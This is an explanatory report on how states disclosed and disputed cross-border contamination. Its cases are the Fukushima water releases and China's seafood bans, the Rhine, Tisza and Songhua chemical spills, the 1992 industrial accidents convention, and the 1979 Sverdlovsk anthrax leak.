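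Japan's Ministry of the Environment sets the legal limit for each radioactive substance in water at the concentration that would give a person a radiation dose averaging one millisievert a year if they drank two litres of the water every day from birth to age 70. People in Japan receive about 2.1 millisieverts a year from natural sources. When water contains several radioactive substances, TEPCO divides the concentration of each by its limit and adds the results. The total may not exceed 1. In 2018 the company admitted that most of the water in its tanks failed this test even without counting tritium. It has to treat that water again before releasing it.

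The legal limit for tritium is 60,000 becquerels per litre, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater to no more than 1,500 becquerels per litre, below the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of 10,000 for drinking water. It may release at most 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year, and it released about 12.7 trillion in the 2024 financial year.

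In April 2021, Japan decided to release the treated water into the sea, then asked the IAEA to review the plan. The agency's task force included independent experts from eleven countries, among them China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. In the *Executive Summary* of its July 2023 report, the agency concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

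The dose figures come from TEPCO's assessment, which the task force examined and made the company extend. An adult who lives near the plant and eats a lot of local seafood would receive about 0.00003 millisieverts a year, less than a thousandth of the regulator's ceiling of 0.05. The same person receives that much from natural radiation in seven or eight minutes. Most of the public argument was about tritium, which accounts for only a few per cent of the dose. More than 90% of the dose from seafood comes from iodine-129, carbon-14, iron-55 and selenium-79. TEPCO had not detected the last two but assumed they were present at the lowest level its instruments could measure. For neighbouring countries, TEPCO's model predicted that by the eastern edge of the modelled area, a few hundred kilometres out to sea, the plant would add less than a hundredth of the tritium that the North Pacific already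 contains.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checked whether Japan's chosen method met international safety standards, but did not compare it with alternatives such as storing the water for longer. In his foreword, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency's report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's policy.

### China, South Korea and the Pacific

TEPCO began the release on 24 August 2023. The same day, China expanded its restrictions on seafood from ten of Japan's 47 prefectures into a ban covering the whole country. Its foreign ministry called the release extremely selfish and irresponsible, and callers from China harassed Japanese businesses and public offices by telephone. Russia joined the ban in October.

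Beijing had raised technical objections well before the release. China and Russia sent Japan a list of questions, and the answers appear in the IAEA's *Communication dated 20 July 2022 received from the Permanent Mission of Japan* (2022). Chinese officials doubted that ALPS would work reliably for decades, that TEPCO's data were accurate and that outsiders could monitor the release properly. These doubts were reasonable, because nobody had ever released water from melted reactors on this scale and TEPCO had a record of concealment, including years of falsified inspection records that came to light in 2002. Opposition also came from within Japan, not only from its rivals. Japan's national fishing federation still opposed the release on its third anniversary, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026).

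A neighbour with such doubts had good reason to ask for its own samples, but much weaker reason to ban fish from all of Japan. The estimated dose was tiny even near the plant, Chinese boats kept fishing in the north-west Pacific, and some Chinese nuclear power stations release more tritium in a year than the Fukushima limit allows.

South Korea's reaction depended largely on who was in office. In April 2021 President Moon Jae-in told officials to look into taking Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. His conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted better relations with Tokyo, and his government accepted the IAEA's conclusions. Heo Gyunyeong, the nuclear engineer who chaired its technical review committee, told reporters that tritium was unlikely to reach levels that could affect health, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[News Terms] Contaminated Water Purification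 Facility 'Multi-Nuclide Removal Facility (ALPS)'*. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, campaigned against the release and went on hunger strike a week after it began, partly in protest at it. Lee became president in June 2025, and South Korea kept taking part in sampling at the plant.

Yoon's government accepted the release of the water but kept South Korea's ban on all fish from eight prefectures around the plant. South Korea had imposed the ban in September 2013, after TEPCO admitted that contaminated groundwater was leaking into the sea. Japan challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2015. A panel ruled in 2018 that the ban discriminated against Japanese fish and restricted trade more than necessary, mainly because tests showed that consumers eating the fish would stay under South Korea's dose limit of one millisievert a year.

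In April 2019 the organization's Appellate Body overturned both findings. The judges held that the panel had relied too heavily on that number, because South Korea also aimed to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They also said the panel should have looked beyond the levels measured in the fish to conditions around the plant that might contaminate fish later. South Korea could keep its ban, although the judges did not decide whether the fish was dangerous or whether science justified the ban. The ruling gives importing countries considerable discretion to restrict imports after an accident. It also makes Worsnop's commitment problem worse, since a government that discloses a release cannot count on trade law to protect its exporters.

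The Pacific island states, which had lived with decades of American, British and French nuclear tests, disagreed about the release. Scientists advising the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation, found TEPCO's data inadequate and urged a delay. Japan's Foreign Ministry lists briefings for the islands from June 2021 and two sessions of "intensive dialogue" in spring 2023, which covered other ways of disposing of the water. By the time of the release, Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, had accepted the IAEA's findings, while the prime minister of Solomon Islands, Manasseh Sogavare, condemned the decision.

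### Sampling, seafood and Taiwan

In September 2024 China and Japan reached an understanding that Japan would let foreign laboratories, including Chinese ones, take their own samples under IAEA supervision, and that China would gradually resume imports. The first mission collected seawater that October. In June 2025 the foreign laboratories sampled treated water before dilution. Nuclear Engineering International reported that results from laboratories in Belgium, China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland agreed with those of the IAEA and TEPCO. That month China reopened its market to seafood from 37 prefectures, but not from Fukushima and nine others, and the first shipment left in early November.

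On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal category that can justify military action. On 19 November China again suspended imports of Japanese seafood. *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products* (Zhao, 2025) quotes the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as saying that Japan had failed to provide technical materials it had promised. Mao also mentioned Takaichi's remarks and the public anger over them. She said Japanese seafood "would find no market" (Tuoi Tre News, *Japanese seafood caught up in escalating diplomatic dispute with China*, 2025). *China reimposes ban on Japanese seafood imports amid diplomatic tensions* (BOL News) reports that the Japanese broadcaster NHK heard a third explanation, that China needed to monitor the water.

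The second halt is much better evidence of China's motives than the first ban or the reopening. A government worried about the water and a government looking for a grievance would both have imposed a ban on the day of the release. The reopening followed the sampling that China had asked for, but relations had also been improving. At the time of the second halt, the water had not changed, the Chinese laboratory's latest published results gave no cause for alarm, and only the political quarrel was new. Neither government has published a full list of what it promised, so Japan may have been late with some documents. But China had let the first shipment go ahead two weeks earlier, so the quarrel probably explains why the paperwork suddenly mattered.

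China's fish trade with South Korea is only limited evidence that good relations help to open markets. In January 2026, China opened its market to South Korean wild-caught fish after a summit between the two countries' leaders. Imports of chilled wild fish through the customs district of Rongcheng rose 85% in the first half of the year, according to Xinhua's *中 식탁 오르는 한국산 수산물 늘었다...중·한 수산업 협력 확대* (2026). However, South Korea's main fishing grounds lie on the far side of Japan from Fukushima, so a government with sincere fears about the water could have made the same choice.

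The second halt was still in place in November 2026, a year after it began. By then the dispute had spread beyond fish. In June China imposed export controls on 40 Japanese entities that it accused of helping Japan to remilitarise, according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026). In Sputnik's *日媒：外交關係惡化衝擊經濟，“中國風險”再凸顯* (2026), a Chinese spokesman blames Japan entirely for the bad relations and cites the Taiwan remarks. If those remarks are the obstacle, more tests of the water are unlikely to reopen the market.

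The sampling continued, however. On 9 July 2026 Chinese experts joined colleagues from South Korea, Russia and Switzerland at the plant to collect diluted water just before its release, according to Japan's Foreign Ministry's *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026). It was the tenth mission in under two years. Chinese participation is weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because sampling takes little effort and is useful to a government whether it fears the water or only wants leverage. But this joint safety measure, which grew out of a trade dispute, outlasted the reopening of trade that was meant to accompany it. TEPCO started its 25th release on 26 October 2026, having put 188,400 tonnes into the sea in the first 24, according to Xinhua's *日本开始第25轮核污染水排海* (2026).

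## Chemical spills on the Rhine, the Tisza and the Songhua

In November 2005 a chemical plant exploded beside the Songhua river in China, and about 100 tonnes of poison drifted towards Russia. Eighteen years later China was the complaining country, when it banned Japanese seafood over the water from Fukushima. Two accidents similar to the Songhua spill had already happened in Europe. A warehouse fire poisoned the Rhine in 1986, and a dam failure sent cyanide down the Tisza, a tributary of the Danube, in 2000. In all three cases, a river carried industrial poison from one country into another, the source was not in serious dispute, and the plants had no military secrets to protect. The spills were also roughly similar in size, but the companies behind them were very different.

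| | Rhine, 1986 | Tisza, 2000 | Songhua, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spilled** | About 30 tonnes of pesticides | 50 to 120 tonnes of cyanide | About 100 tonnes of benzene, aniline and nitrobenzene |
| **Delay before a warning** | Two days (waterworks downstream) | About 20 hours (Hungary) | About ten days (public disclosure) |
| **Company** | Sandoz, private and rich | Aurul, a small Australian-Romanian venture | A subsidiary of China's state oil company |
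| **Paid to victims abroad** | About 43 million Swiss francs | Nothing through the courts | No money, but equipment and a dam |

### The fire at Sandoz

*The Rhine red, the fish dead* (Giger, 2009) traces the Rhine accident to a blowtorch that workers at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz used to shrink-wrap a blue pigment in a warehouse at Schweizerhalle, just upstream of Basel. The flame probably set the pigment glowing without smoke, and some hours later, just after midnight on 1 November 1986, the building was on fire. Sandoz had built the warehouse for machinery, and it lacked adequate smoke detectors and sprinklers, although it held about 1,250 tonnes of chemicals.

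Letting the warehouse burn down would have spared the river. But the building next to it contained phosgene, an extremely poisonous gas, so some 160 firefighters put the fire out as fast as they could. At least 10,000 cubic metres of the water they used ran into the Rhine, mostly through a drain for clean cooling water, and turned the river red.

Sandoz first said that the colour came from a harmless dye. This was true, but the company used the dye to mark highly toxic mercury compounds. Its stock records were so poor that it had to amend its published list of chemicals several times. According to the chronology in *The Rhine* (2016), by the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR), waterworks downstream got their first information from Sandoz on 3 November, two days after the fire. On 18 November the company reported that the warehouse had also held 1.9 tonnes of endosulfan,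 a highly toxic insecticide.

By then the poison had killed almost all the eels along 400 kilometres of river. Waterworks stopped drawing from the Rhine, lorries brought drinking water to 25,000 people in one German town, and breweries in Düsseldorf stopped production. Giger, a Swiss chemist who worked on the aftermath, thinks the riverbanks would have filtered out the pesticides before they reached anyone's tap. The late warning therefore probably made nobody ill, but the waterworks could not have known that at the time.

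Sandoz could not control the information for long, because a monitoring station just downstream of Basel was already collecting water samples that week. Scientists compared the samples with Sandoz's stock lists and found atrazine, a weedkiller the company had not stored. It came from another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, which had been releasing wastewater from an earlier accident without reporting it. Some people suspected Ciba-Geigy of using the fire as cover, but the release had begun a few days before the fire.

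The Sandoz fire came six months after Chernobyl, and protesters in Basel nicknamed their city "Tchernobâle". Governments downstream were angry too. They had grounds for a claim against Switzerland, which admitted that it had regulated the industry too loosely, but none of them brought one. Their citizens and agencies claimed from Sandoz instead, and the company settled for about 43 million Swiss francs by most accounts. West Germany had a reason for restraint, since its own chemical industry lined the same river, and the German company BASF spilled weedkiller into it later in the same month as the fire.

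### The Rhine Action Programme

The ministers responsible for the Rhine met eleven days after the fire and again in December, and adopted the Rhine Action Programme in Strasbourg on 1 October 1987. The ICPR, which the countries along the river had founded in 1950, drafted the programme, much as IAEA staff had drafted the nuclear treaties of 1986.

Until then, the commission had achieved little against chemical pollution. Its members signed a convention on the subject in 1976, but ten years later they had agreed limits for only a few substances. France and the Netherlands spent much of that time quarrelling over salt from French potash mines. But the commission had a shared monitoring programme and officials who were used to working together. Once the fire made ministers want an agreement, they were able to reach one in eleven months.

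The ministers aimed by 2000 to bring back vanished species such as salmon, keep the water fit for drinking supplies, and make the sediment cleaner. They also promised to halve discharges of about 40 substances between 1985 and 1995 and to cut heavy metals by 70%. These were the first measurable targets for the river. Each country could largely choose its own methods. In 1988 the ministers added measures against accidents, including safer storage, basins to catch firefighting water, and better warning centres.

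By 2000, discharges of most of the priority pollutants from factories and sewage works had fallen by 70 to 100%, according to ICPR's *Rhine Action Programme (1987)*. The commission is judging its own work, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because governments had been building sewage works since the 1970s. Wastewater treatment, which does not prevent warehouse fires, took €9 billion of the roughly €13 billion spent on the programme between 1989 and 1995.

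The number of alerts is better evidence about accidents. Giger reports that it fell from almost 60 a year in the late 1980s to around 15, and that companies now usually report their own spills. National laws contributed to the decline. Switzerland, for example, has required basins for firefighting water since 1991. The salmon population, however, could not yet sustain itself in 2015, even though a record 228 salmon passed the fish ladder at Iffezheim that year. Dams still blocked the way to Basel.

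Joint monitoring has also lasted. Since the early 1990s Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg have run a station together at Weil am Rhein, on their border. In early 2006 its staff detected 4.5 tonnes of toxic dimethylaniline in the river, from a leak the company responsible had not known about. When one of the seven main warning centres between Basel and Arnhem learns of a serious accident, it alerts everyone downstream, and a computer model predicts when the pollution will arrive.

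According to the ICPR, politicians were willing to spend so much and to enforce strict rules on companies because the fire had badly damaged the reputation of the chemical industry along the Rhine. If that is right, public anger helped cooperation, and it could do so because most of it was directed at a company and not at the Swiss state.

### Cyanide in the Tisza

Aurul, a company in Baia Mare in north-western Romania, used cyanide to extract gold and silver from old mining waste. On the evening of 30 January 2000, rain and melting snow overfilled its waste pond and washed away about 25 metres of the dam. About 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped into streams that feed the Tisza. UNEP/OCHA's *Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare Romania* (2000), a United Nations mission report, records that Aurul told the local environment agency at 11 p.m., an hour after the breach.

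The agency then took about ten hours to inform the water authority, according to UNEP/OCHA's *The Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare, Romania* (2019). Hungary received its first written warning at 6:20 p.m. on 31 January, and a formal alarm through the Danube countries' emergency warning system two and a half hours later. The cyanide crossed the border at about 4 p.m. the next day. Hungary's Ministry for Environment, which had no reason to favour Romania, gives these warning and crossing times in its *Preliminary evaluation of the cyanide pollution in the rivers Szamos and Tisza* (2000).

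Hungary therefore had most of a day to prepare. Its engineers shut off side channels and raised the water level behind a dam to dilute the cyanide, and the city of Szolnok, which gets its drinking water from the Tisza, closed its intake for eleven hours while the worst of the cyanide passed. The UN mission concluded that the warning system had worked adequately. The alert centre used it again in March to notify Hungary and Ukraine when a second Romanian mining dam failed, at Baia Borsa.

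Despite good warnings, Hungary and Romania disagreed about the damage from the cyanide spill at Baia Mare. Hungary counted 1,240 tonnes of dead fish, while Romania reported very few on its own territory. Both could be right, because the rivers around Baia Mare were already so polluted that people called one of them the Dead River. Hungary also calculated that 100 to 120 tonnes of cyanide had flowed past its measuring points, while the UN estimated 50 to 100 tonnes. The UN team could not settle the matter because it took its samples about three weeks after the cyanide had passed.

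Romania refused to compensate any of its neighbours, and both the government and the company said the neighbours were exaggerating, according to Hlušičková and Vícha (2023), in *Přeshraniční znečištění v případu úniku kyanidu z těžebního provozu v Baia Mare*. The chairman of Esmeralda Exploration, the Australian firm that owned half of Aurul, suggested that a natural rise in silt and salt might have killed the fish. That was implausible, because fish died in large numbers as the cyanide passed. Romania had a better case that the lasting harm was exaggerated. Plankton recovered within days, and almost five years later the environmental news service edie (2004) reported a UN assessment that found wildlife largely recovering.

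The European Commission set up an international task force in February 2000, which reported that December. It blamed badly designed dams, poor monitoring and weather that was severe but not exceptional, according to WISE Uranium Project's *The Aurul S.A. tailings dam failure (Baia Mare, Romania)* (2001). The UN mission had already found that Aurul was operating within its permits and that Romanian law classed the plant as an ordinary risk that needed no special emergency planning, so the state had failed as well as the company. Even so, Romania let the plant restart in June, six months before the task force reported.

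Hungary said it would sue Aurul, Esmeralda and Romania, but it pursued only the companies. The claim against Esmeralda was for 181.7 million Australian dollars, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Tisza claim*, and in December 2001 a Budapest court began hearing a claim of about $102 million against Aurul. According to Reuters' *Hungary claims $100 millon over cyanide river spill* (2001), the Romanian government owned 45% of Aurul. Aurul and its successor company both went bankrupt, and Esmeralda declared itself insolvent. The court discontinued the case, and Hungary's citizens bore the loss, as European farmers had after Chernobyl.

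The joint safety measures came mostly from the European Union. Hungary and Romania both wanted to join it, and Romania opened its membership talks in the month the task force began work, so it had to consider the EU's opinion. In 2003 the EU extended the Seveso directive, its law on major industrial hazards, to more kinds of mining waste. A separate mining-waste directive, adopted in 2006, limits cyanide in the ponds of new sites to 10 parts per million. The liquid that Aurul pumped into its pond contained about 120 parts per million of free cyanide alone.

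The 2006 directive also requires operators to set money aside before they start. That money is for meeting the terms of the permit and restoring the land, so it would not have compensated Hungary for the fish it lost. A protocol on civil liability, signed in Kyiv in 2003, would have let victims abroad claim such losses from the operator without proving fault, but only Hungary ratified it and it has never come into force. Other governments were much more willing to accept stricter rules for mines than open-ended liability for accidents.

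### The Songhua spill

The explosion at the Jilin Petrochemical plant in north-eastern China on 13 November 2005 killed five people and led to the evacuation of 10,000. Local authorities took ten days to disclose that the Songhua was contaminated, according to an AFP story on TerraDaily. The central government knew for part of that time. The UN Environment Programme's *The Songhua River Spill* (2005) shows that the national environment agency sent monitoring instructions downstream on 18 November. Harbin, a city of four million people, then shut off its water supply for about four days. On 26 November Li Zhaoxing, the foreign minister, apologised to the Russian ambassador and agreed to open a hotline.

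UNEP could not verify when China first told Russia about the Songhua spill. The Chinese agency wrote the UNEP team's terms of reference and refused to let it bring a public health expert. The team could not visit the plant and took no samples of its own, so its account of the monitoring rests on Chinese data.

The late disclosure did less harm abroad than it might have, because the slick moved at only 1 to 1.5 kilometres an hour and had far to travel. According to OCHA (2005), the UN's humanitarian office, Russian officials expected at the start of December that it would reach the Amur, the border river, between the 10th and the 12th. Russia had about two weeks to prepare for a danger to a million people, much longer than Hungary had in 2000. Bottled-water producers in the region raised their daily output from 75 tonnes to 1,525.

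Some Russian politicians wanted to make China pay. Viktor Shudegov, a committee chairman in the upper house of parliament, said Russia would sue in international courts, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *China's Chemical Spill Irritates Relations with Russia*. Within weeks this talk had stopped. When the governor of Khabarovsk, the largest Russian city in the slick's path, mentioned that his region would spend 200 million roubles (about $7 million), President Vladimir Putin's envoy corrected him in public and said the damage had to be assessed first. In January Shudegov proposed insurance for hazardous plants instead of a lawsuit.

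Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Damage Control for Russia and China After Chemical Spill* (2006) attributes the change to both governments' wish to protect their "strategic partnership". Pollution near Khabarovsk also stayed well below permitted levels, which helped. Jilin Petrochemical belonged to China's state oil company, so a claim against it would have been hard to separate from a claim against Beijing. Chinese regulators later fined it one million yuan, then about $130,000.

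China gave Russia practical help instead of money. It donated monitoring instruments and 150 tonnes of activated carbon for filtering water. At Russia's request, it also built a dam across a side channel, which kept polluted water away from Khabarovsk's intakes. On 12 December the two sides agreed to take up to 72 water samples a day together and to divide each one into three parts, one for each country and one to keep in case of arbitration. This was a simple way to prevent disputes over the measurements. Hungary and Romania had measured the cyanide separately, and afterwards nobody could say whose figures were right.

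Joint sampling did not end every dispute. In May 2006 China Daily (2006) reported a Chinese statement that pollution had not risen when the ice melted. AsiaNews' *More toxic pollution from China's Songhua River reaching Russia* reported that a Russian official said on television that month that some toxins in the Amur were 30 times over the limit. The two claims could both be true, because the Chinese one concerned benzene-related chemicals and the Songhua also carried years of other industrial waste.

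In January 2008 China and Russia signed an agreement on the use and protection of their shared waters. It provides for joint monitoring, emergency warnings and a joint commission to oversee the work. UNEP had recommended a wider international commission for the whole river basin, and wrongly cited the Rhine commission as one that governments had set up after the Basel fire. The Rhine commission was already 36 years old when the warehouse burned, which did much to help the Rhine countries agree quickly in 1987. China and Russia had to set up their commission after the accident, which took just over two years.

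### The 1992 convention on industrial accidents

The Sandoz fire also helped produce a general treaty. In 1992 members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which covers Europe, Central Asia and North America, adopted the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents in Helsinki. It came into force on 19 April 2000, eleven weeks after the dam broke at Baia Mare.

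Article 10 requires a state to notify affected parties "without delay" when an industrial accident on its territory causes, or could cause, serious effects in another country, or when such an accident is imminent. The warning must give the time, place, type and scale of the accident, the substances involved if known, and the likely severity of the effects. Article 17 requires each party to name one point of contact for sending and receiving these warnings and one for requests for help, preferably the same office, and to keep them running around the clock.

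Like the nuclear convention of 1986, the treaty leaves the judgment of whether an accident's effects abroad could be serious to the state where it began. It does not cover nuclear accidents, accidents at military installations, releases of genetically modified organisms or most oil spills at sea. It also excludes dam failures, but not the industrial accidents they cause, and the UNECE treated the Baia Mare spill as an industrial accident from the start.

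A near-miss creates no duty to warn anyone once the danger has passed. European governments share information about near-misses through eMARS, the European Commission's public database. According to the OECD, it contains more than 900 reports of chemical accidents and near-misses. Engineers can learn from these reports years later, long after anyone has to make urgent decisions such as whether to close a water intake.

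The delay on each river began inside the country where the accident happened, so a duty to notify other governments would not by itself have prevented it. Sandoz was slow to tell the waterworks, one Romanian agency was slow to tell another, and officials in Jilin kept quiet. The convention partly addresses this by requiring parties to run efficient notification systems at every appropriate level of government.

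About 40 states and the European Union have joined the UNECE's 1992 convention on industrial accidents, including Russia, Romania, Hungary and Switzerland. The United States and Canada signed it in 1992 but never ratified it, and they rely on their own joint plan for spills along their border. China, which is not a UNECE member, has not joined, and neither have India and Japan. At the time of the 2005 Songhua spill, the convention therefore required Russia to warn its European neighbours of a chemical accident but did not require China to warn Russia. Under the OECD's non-binding guidelines, which also cover the United States, Canada and Japan, governments should notify neighbours without delay.

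## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979 and the US Army's anthrax shipments of 2015

The 1992 convention on industrial accidents exempts military installations. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one such installation, in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 66 people. The spores harmed nobody abroad. Evidence that the plant had been making biological weapons alarmed foreign governments, because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans them. In 2015 a US Army laboratory sent live anthrax by mistake to South Korea and eight other countries. Nobody fell ill, and the United States admitted the mistake.

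### The missing filter

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. Its bacteria form spores that can survive in soil for years, and people usually catch it through the skin from infected animals or hides. Inhaling the spores is rarer and much more deadly. Compound 19, a military microbiology centre in southern Sverdlovsk, secretly produced anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without one.

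The first patients reached hospital on 4 April. Over the following weeks fire brigades washed trees and buildings, police shot stray dogs, and about 80% of the 59,000 people clinics considered eligible took a vaccine. The authorities also confiscated uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters warning against eating it. These meat measures could not help anyone who had already breathed in the spores.

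The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records, so the number of deaths is still uncertain. Soviet doctors later gave a figure of 64. In the 1990s the Russian government listed 68 dead for compensation. Doctors who re-examined tissue samples ruled out anthrax in three people on that list. An autopsy had also found anthrax in an unidentified man who was not on it, which brings the total to 66. Early rumours of a thousand deaths were almost certainly wrong.

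### The accusation of 1980

The rumours reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt. The CIA at first thought the evidence too weak to blame a weapons plant. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount these findings from declassified documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*.

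In March 1980 American diplomats in Moscow asked the Soviet government what had happened in Sverdlovsk. The foreign ministry replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which traders had sold in breach of veterinary rules. But White House officials had already leaked the story to the press, and newspapers around the world were reporting a Soviet treaty violation. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, writes that some people thought leaking the story had ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly. The Soviet news agency TASS answered with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of trying to speed up the arms race. Later that month the United States proposed confidential talks between the two countries' doctors and veterinarians, but by August it still considered the Soviet replies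 unsatisfactory.

Quieter diplomacy would probably have failed too, because Moscow could not tell the truth without admitting to much more than an accident. The Biological Weapons Convention bans only germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful use, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. The Soviet government could in theory have admitted a leak and said it came from vaccine research, but foreign experts would then have asked how much anthrax the plant held and what its equipment was for. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

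The Soviet biological weapons programme was more highly classified than the nuclear one because, unlike nuclear weapons, it was illegal. For that reason, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a study from the US National Defense University, Moscow could not acknowledge it "in any way". Few officials knew it existed. After Chernobyl, by contrast, Legasov could spend days describing the reactor's failure without admitting to a treaty violation.

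The accusation came three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and American officials repeated it through the 1980s. Government lawyers studied how to bring formal charges, but the United States never took the case to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to investigate the outbreak.

### Why some scientists believed the meat story

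The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's scepticism probably grew when he and other investigators discredited another American charge, that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia.

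Meselson spent years asking to discuss the outbreak with Soviet doctors, and in 1986 he met four of them in Moscow. In April 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented their account of the outbreak to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson called the account plausible, and the next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it. But he also called for more data, including the tissue samples and interviews with survivors.

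There were good reasons to take the Soviet account seriously:

- Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968.
- The Soviet doctors showed photographs of damaged intestines from the autopsies, and doctors can hardly tell inhaled anthrax from the food-borne kind by symptoms alone.
- New cases appeared for about six weeks, while the best estimate of the time between breathing in spores and falling ill was two to six days, so a single cloud did not seem to fit.

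American analysts had also noticed the timing problem, and they explained it by assuming that the cloud had killed the first victims and beef from contaminated cattle had killed the later ones. The CIA was right about the source of the outbreak but wrong about the beef. It also noticed that the Soviet account did not easily explain why most of the victims were men. Soviet doctors said this was because the head of a household gets the largest portion of meat.

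The 1988 exchange was unusually open by Soviet standards, but it misled the people who took part. The visitors had chosen what to show, and nobody from abroad could yet go to Sverdlovsk to check.

### Yeltsin's admission and the wind on 2 April

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was correct. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "that our military developments were the cause". The admission harmed him less than it would have harmed any Soviet leader, since he could blame a state that no longer existed and generals who, he said, had deceived him.

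Meselson's team arrived the following month and returned in August 1993. They reconstructed the outbreak without the hospital records, using the government's list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and with the relatives and friends of 43 victims (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, designed the interviews to establish where each patient had been in the first days of April.

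The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, some of whom had survived. It marked each patient on a map where they had probably spent the daytime, usually at work, but at home for pensioners and night-shift workers. Sixty of the 66 were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the leak. They were army reservists who had attended daytime classes inside it that week, starting on Monday 2 April. The first victims fell ill on 4 April, so the spores must have escaped between those dates. Three-hourly wind readings from the city's airport, ten kilometres away, showed that in that period the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from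 that direction.

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the furthest 50 kilometres away. The earliest livestock death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April, which was a serious problem for the meat story because the animals had to fall ill well before the people. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the team found no diagnosis for it. The researchers also calculated how a cloud of spores would have spread in the weather on the day of the suspected release. The zones of equal dose were long and thin, like the strip on the map.

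A Russian official had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the fence than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud gets wider as it thins out. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose at the centre of their modelled cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four. Experiments with monkeys had also shown that spores can stay alive in the lungs for weeks. If everyone had breathed them in on 2 April, the longest delay before illness among those who died was 43 days, well within the range for the monkeys. A single release therefore explained the outbreak without contaminated beef.

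How much anthrax escaped is still in dispute. About 2% of the workers died in a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind. If 8,000 spores would kill half the people who breathe them in, and susceptibility varies widely, then nine spores would kill 2%, and the plant would have released about four billion spores, a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times higher, or nearly a gram. American military experts thought pounds had escaped, and one of them, William Patrick, said that he and his colleagues "hooted" at the estimate. Several kilograms would be too much for vaccine research, but a gram is compatible with it and could also have leaked from a large factory. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what the Soviet army was making, and the testimony of people who had worked in the programme is much better.

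In 1998, after Yeltsin's admission, a senior Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still denied that the army was responsible. He argued that nobody on the base had fallen ill, that a military release would have killed everyone within two or three days, and that foreign experts had found four different strains of the bacterium. The compensation list, which includes five residents of Compound 19, contradicts his first argument, and the monkey experiments contradict his second. According to Miller's *Anthrax mystery*, a later study of tissue from two victims found one ordinary strain, similar to those used in vaccines.

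### Declarations, visits and a failed protocol

On 26 September 1986, the day the IAEA's special session on Chernobyl ended in Vienna, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in Geneva to report to one another on their high-security laboratories and on outbreaks of disease that seem unusual. The promise about outbreaks fits Sverdlovsk so closely that the negotiators probably had it in mind. In 1991 the members added reports on biological defence programmes, according to NTI, an American non-profit group focused on weapons of mass destruction.

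These reports are voluntary in practice, and the state where an outbreak happens decides whether it is unusual. Pelzer's criticism of the nuclear convention applies here too, since Moscow could have called a few dozen anthrax cases normal in a region where anthrax was common. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence building measures* that few governments take part and that the completeness and accuracy of the submissions are in doubt.

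Foreign experts got into Soviet laboratories because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989; the leak alone had not been enough. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to keep the biological weapons programme hidden while Britain and the United States protested. In January 1991 Gorbachev allowed American and British experts to visit four institutes. Staff at one kept them out of the plague laboratories by citing quarantine. At another, officials contradicted a technician who had just admitted to research on smallpox.

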